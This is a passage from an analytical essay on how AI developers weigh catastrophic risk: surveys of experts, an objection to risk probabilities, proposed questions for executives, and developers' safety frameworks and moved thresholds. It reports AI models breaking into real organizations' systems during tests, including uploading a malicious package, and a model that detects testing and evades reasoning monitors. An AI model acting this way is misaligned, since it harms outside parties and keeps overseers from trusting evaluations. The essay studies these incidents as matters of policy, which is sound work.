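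A stronger objection is that these people are unusual. Hubinger, Turner and Christiano have worked on AI safety, a field that attracts people who already think AI is dangerous. Thousands of other employees have not given estimates, and there is no way to tell whether they are less worried, equally worried, or afraid of damaging their careers. Research on AI experts in general has found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. This may be because learning about those ideas makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn about them.

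The surveys may have a similar bias. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed an "existential-risk perspective". Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which counts against some kinds of bias, but worried researchers could still have been more likely to answer within every group. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%, so its low figure for existential risk may also be biased.

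Unrepresentative statements can show that some of the people who control AI companies see a large risk, but not what share of developers do. If a company's chief executive understands the risk, ignorance is a poor explanation of the company's decisions. The executives' own statements are enough to show this understanding at xAI and Anthropic, but other companies would need separate evidence.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

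The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events, like an insurer's record of car accidents, or a well-tested theory from which to calculate it. Human extinction from AI has neither, so any estimate of its probability is a personal judgment. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a personal judgment qualifies, even when an expert gives it a number.

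They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that often have a substantial chance of going either way, such as who will win an election. A forecaster could be excellent at these and still put rare disasters at 1% when the right figure is 0.01%. Exposing that error would take about 300 unrelated forecasts of 1%, with none of the events happening, and nobody can collect such a record for human extinction.

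This is a good reason for governments not to treat 10% as a measurement, but the objection applies equally to low estimates. If no one can support 10%, no one can support 0.001% either, and a developer can't use the lack of data to show that a release is safe. Price's rule would put the burden of proof on the developer, while Narayanan and Kapoor presume it lies with whoever wants to restrict others. They and Price disagree mostly about who should have to act on uncertain evidence, and more accurate forecasts would not settle that.

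A developer also can't avoid estimating the risk, though a government might. If the company in the example counts everyone's gains and losses and releases now, its decision makes sense only if the risk is below about 0.055%, even if it never writes that number down. Refusing to discuss probabilities would hide this assumption from the company's own staff.

The reliability of the estimates also matters less for predicting what developers will do than for predicting what AI will do. Amodei's 25% could be worthless as a forecast and still be good evidence of what he believes. To explain why he continues to develop AI, we would also need to know how much risk he considers acceptable.

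### Asking for a limit as well as an estimate

For the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 111 national security practitioners and policymakers gave both the risk they expected from humans losing control of AI and the risk they would tolerate. Of these, 61% expected a risk at or above the most they would tolerate. Mariami Tkeshelashvili's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* adds that most respondents expected AI systems with roughly human-level general ability within a very few years.

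The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The respondents were not developers, and most had no revenue to lose from a delay, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI executive would answer. But the two questions would be good ones to ask executives.

The specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave only an expected risk. MIT Sloan describes the catastrophic risks they estimated as far above standard thresholds of tolerability. By that comparison, AI falls short of standards set for other hazards, but an executive might reject those standards. Someone who exceeds a limit they chose themselves can't object that the standard isn't theirs.

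The two answers would also distinguish between executives who make the same decision for different reasons. In the table, three imaginary executives all release a model.

| Expected risk from the release | Risk the executive would tolerate | Why the executive releases | What might change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | Thinks the danger is very small | Evidence that the model is dangerous |
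| 0.5% | 1% | Accepts a risk that most people might reject | Liability, or a legal limit on risk |
| 5% | 1% | Expects a rival to release anyway | An agreement that binds the rival |

The third executive would look reckless if researchers asked only how much risk each executive expects, even though the third tolerates no more risk than the second. Asking only how much risk they tolerate would not reveal that the third executive already expects more than that. Showing the third executive more evidence of danger would achieve little, because this executive already believes the release is too dangerous.

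Asking both questions also makes imprecise numbers less of a problem. If an executive says 1% but means something closer to 0.1%, both answers may be off in the same way, and the comparison would still be valid. The comparison would fail if the executive gave the expected risk as a figure of speech but considered the limit carefully.

Executives might adjust their answers to look consistent. Someone who has just put the probability of catastrophe at 5% may hesitate to say that the highest acceptable probability is 1%, because that would raise the question of why they are still building AI. Researchers could randomly vary which question comes first, or ask the two questions months apart. They would also have to promise anonymity, since no chief executive is likely to say publicly that the company's next product exceeds an acceptable risk. With so few companies, even anonymous answers might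 be easy to trace, so the survey would work better if it also included senior staff.

The questions would need to specify the event, the period and the decision. An executive could estimate the probability that a particular release leads to more than a million deaths or a permanent loss of human control within five years, and then the probability if the company waited six months. The difference is the risk added by releasing now. The executive could repeat both estimates assuming a rival releases a similar model first, and state how much added risk would be too much. Researchers would have to collect the answers before the decision, because an executive who has already released a model has a reason to remember a higher limit than the one they set.

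## What AI developers have done

No leading AI company has published both the risk it expects from a release and the most risk it would accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the conditions for going ahead. Their conduct also shows something about how they weigh risk, including how they reacted when their own models broke into other organizations' systems and what they released while calling for a slower pace.

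### Limits without numbers

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" across the industry. These are risks of the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. The policy lists four dangerous capabilities, one of which is helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. It recommends that a developer whose models reach any of the four make a "strong argument" that those models won't cause a catastrophe. It gives no highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, so a developer could not use it to determine whether a 0.1% risk is too high.

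When Anthropic (2026) introduced regular risk reports in February, it wrote that they would "quantify risk", but their overall ratings are phrases such as "very low" and "low". The case about misalignment in the August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on similar phrases. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that the company has failed to notice, is "very unlikely", and that its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. If these phrases mean 0.1% and 80%, the risk from this source is at most 0.02%. If they mean 2% and 60%, it is at most 0.8%. The company in the earlier example could accept a risk of 0.02% even if it counted everyone's gains and losses, but not 0.8%.

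In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI classes dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement as "high" or "critical" and requires safeguards accordingly. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the structure more sensible than the previous version's, but objects that the company generally doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a procedure for deciding which risks are acceptable and tiers for several dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI wrote it to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and still treats the older framework as its foundation. Google DeepMind likewise uses its framework to name critical levels of capability and assess whether the safeguards for them are adequate.

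Executives usually have the final say. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the leadership decides.

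Companies have some reason not to set numerical limits on the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can measure that probability, and a fixed limit would tempt staff to produce estimates just below it. But without a number, outsiders can't tell how close a company has come to its limit, or whether it has one.

An outside reviewer can at least check a developer's reasoning. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The company had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view partly on tests it had run.

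### Limits that moved

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only with the required safeguards. Since February 2026, it has instead promised some precautions regardless of what rivals do, and recommended stricter ones that it will not commit to adopting alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

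Anthropic has also changed requirements shortly before they applied. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main misuse danger was people tricking a model into helping them.

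OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old scale rated models after safeguards were applied and the new one rates their capabilities before then. OpenAI also promised to relax its requirements only after confirming that a rival's actions had changed the risks, to announce any such change, and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it might decide whether to adopt its own framework based on whether other developers adopted similar protections.

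Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that an earlier version of this threshold had been crossed was "becoming increasingly difficult". In April it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it decided not to count a speed-up that merely offset a slowdown from other causes. If progress would have fallen to half its former rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration.

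Each of these changes may be justified, but NASA's engineers also had a technical reason each time they widened the range of O-ring damage they considered normal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify any threshold they cross without apparent harm.

### Just under the threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version it gave to METR. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

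Anthropic's public statement was therefore consistent with its best estimate, but the margin of 1.5% was far smaller than the uncertainty. METR later used scores on a range of tests to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Some outside experts had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

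In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. These judgments are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning of danger.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and took no payment. Anthropic had a veto over an earlier METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but did not use it. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could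 help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but removing the evidence also protects the company's commercial lead.

In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models, though under its policy either kind of evidence is enough.

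Anthropic does not have to pause when it meets the threshold. Its plans for this stage include new security projects, detailed logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. A company gives up little by acknowledging that it has crossed such a threshold, so the admission is weak evidence that Anthropic would acknowledge crossing one that required it to stop work.

### When models entered real systems

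Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

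In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned rather than blaming the configuration error alone. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Its judgment that the behavior was misaligned is the "vulnerable" interpretation from the near-miss experiments, in which people see a disaster that almost happened.

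Anthropic also pointed to the incidents when it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in August. AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026) describes the change as an adjustment for uncertainty rather than a response to a particular failed test. Anthropic therefore did not treat the incidents as reassuring, but it kept releasing models. It may have concluded that a "low" risk was still acceptable, or the higher estimate may have had little influence on its decisions.

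Meta and Google confirmed what had happened, but their confirmations don't show whether they saw it as a warning or as proof that they could contain the damage. Three companies had the same kind of failure within a few months, which suggests that keeping a model isolated during tests is harder than any of them had assumed. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tests the companies ran.

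*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post, discusses another failure that the August report revealed. The automated screening that Anthropic used as a safeguard against chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. Anthropic then revised its earlier rating of that risk. Anyone who had counted those months as a clean record would have credited the safeguard for results it was not fully responsible for.

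Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic disclosed much of this without being required to. Comparing the companies' records could therefore mislead, because the company that discloses the most can look the most dangerous.

### Calling for a slower pace

In September 2026, according to Brinsa, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated office work. But according to Mowshowitz's review of the system card that month, OpenAI also found that Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both of these findings about Astra make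 good results on safety tests less reassuring.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is:

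exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower score.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

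Both companies want limits that apply to everyone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. Supporting a shared limit commits a company to little until the others agree. Such a limit can also help whoever is behind, and in mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second to Fable 5.2. OpenAI's proposal may still be sincere, since a developer that wanted to slow down but feared its rivals would propose the same thing.

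It would be expensive for a developer to slow down while its competitors did not. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is in effect already relying on rapid growth.

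### Four explanations for going ahead

A company that warns of catastrophe but keeps releasing stronger models may be underweighting the risk or care mainly about its own losses. It may also expect a rival to go ahead anyway, or believe that its participation makes the world safer or brings benefits that justify the danger. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the company will act.

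| Explanation | Reaction to a near miss | Reaction to a binding agreement | Reaction to liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It underweights the risk | Feels reassured, or is careful for a while | Sees little need for one | Ignores a remote lawsuit but notices an annual insurance premium |
| Most of the loss falls on others | Fixes whatever threatens its profits or reputation | Resists limits on profitable releases | Becomes more careful, up to the amount it could pay |
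| A rival would go ahead anyway | Makes repairs that don't put it behind | Signs if the agreement binds its rivals | Accepts it if rivals face it too |
| Its participation lowers the risk, or the benefits justify it | Shares the lessons and sees a greater need for careful developers | Signs unless less careful developers would gain, or the world would lose large benefits | Objects to paying for harms without being paid for wider benefits |

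Anthropic kept releasing models at a steady pace after it raised its risk rating, which is consistent with underweighting small probabilities of catastrophe. The company's harsh judgment of its own models and executives' calls for limits on the whole industry fit this explanation less well. But those executives could take the total danger seriously and still give too little weight to the small part of it that comes with each release, since their public warnings are mostly about the future of AI and they make release decisions one model at a time.

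A company's finances can give it a reason to go ahead when others would bear most of the loss, though no company says this is why it does so. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But Anthropic disclosed embarrassing incidents in the months before its share sale. This could show concern for the public, though a company selling shares can also be sued if it hides important risks.

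There is little evidence about the effect of liability, because no developer has yet had to pay for an AI catastrophe. Based on mid-2025 finances, Trout thought Anthropic might be able to raise $20 billion to cover a claim. By October 2026 it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so it could pay a $20 billion claim outright and has more reason to avoid one. But $131 billion is only about 0.13% of the damage in the earlier example.

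Fear of rivals is the explanation closest to the reasons the companies give. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all take into account what other developers do. The White House accord of September 2026 is a poor test of this explanation because it did not require the companies that signed it to slow down. A commitment by Anthropic is a better test. If Anthropic has a model that crosses its research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But this commitment applies only when no rival is close, which is when Anthropic has the least to lose by delaying. OpenAI was just behind it in November, so Anthropic could reasonably say that the condition was not met.

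Anthropic also argues that its participation is good for safety. It says responsible developers need to stay in business to do safety research and influence policy, and it promises to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its decision to let METR examine its internal data fits this argument, since few companies give critics so much access. Its place at the top of the rankings is harder to explain, because a company could probably do much of the same research from slightly behind the leader. Anthropic could answer that the leader has more influence over policy and over its rivals. Every developer can make this argument, including OpenAI, which describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, but they can't all be more careful than their average rival.

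Most of these companies' public actions have more than one possible explanation. Even Anthropic's decision to keep its strongest model in-house could reflect caution, cost or a wish for secrecy. A selfish developer would also have good reason to claim that it fears its rivals or makes AI safer, since those are the most sympathetic reasons for going ahead. The people who approve a release may also have different motives. One executive might vote for it because they dismiss the danger, and another because they fear a rival.

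A binding agreement with reliable inspections would reveal more about why developers go ahead, because they could no longer say that their rivals would ignore the limits. A developer that had gone ahead only because it feared its rivals should then slow down willingly. One that cared mainly about its own losses would look for exemptions, and one that trusted its own carefulness might argue that the limits should apply only to others. Records of what executives said before each release would also help, especially if they showed whether anyone had asked how much risk was too much.
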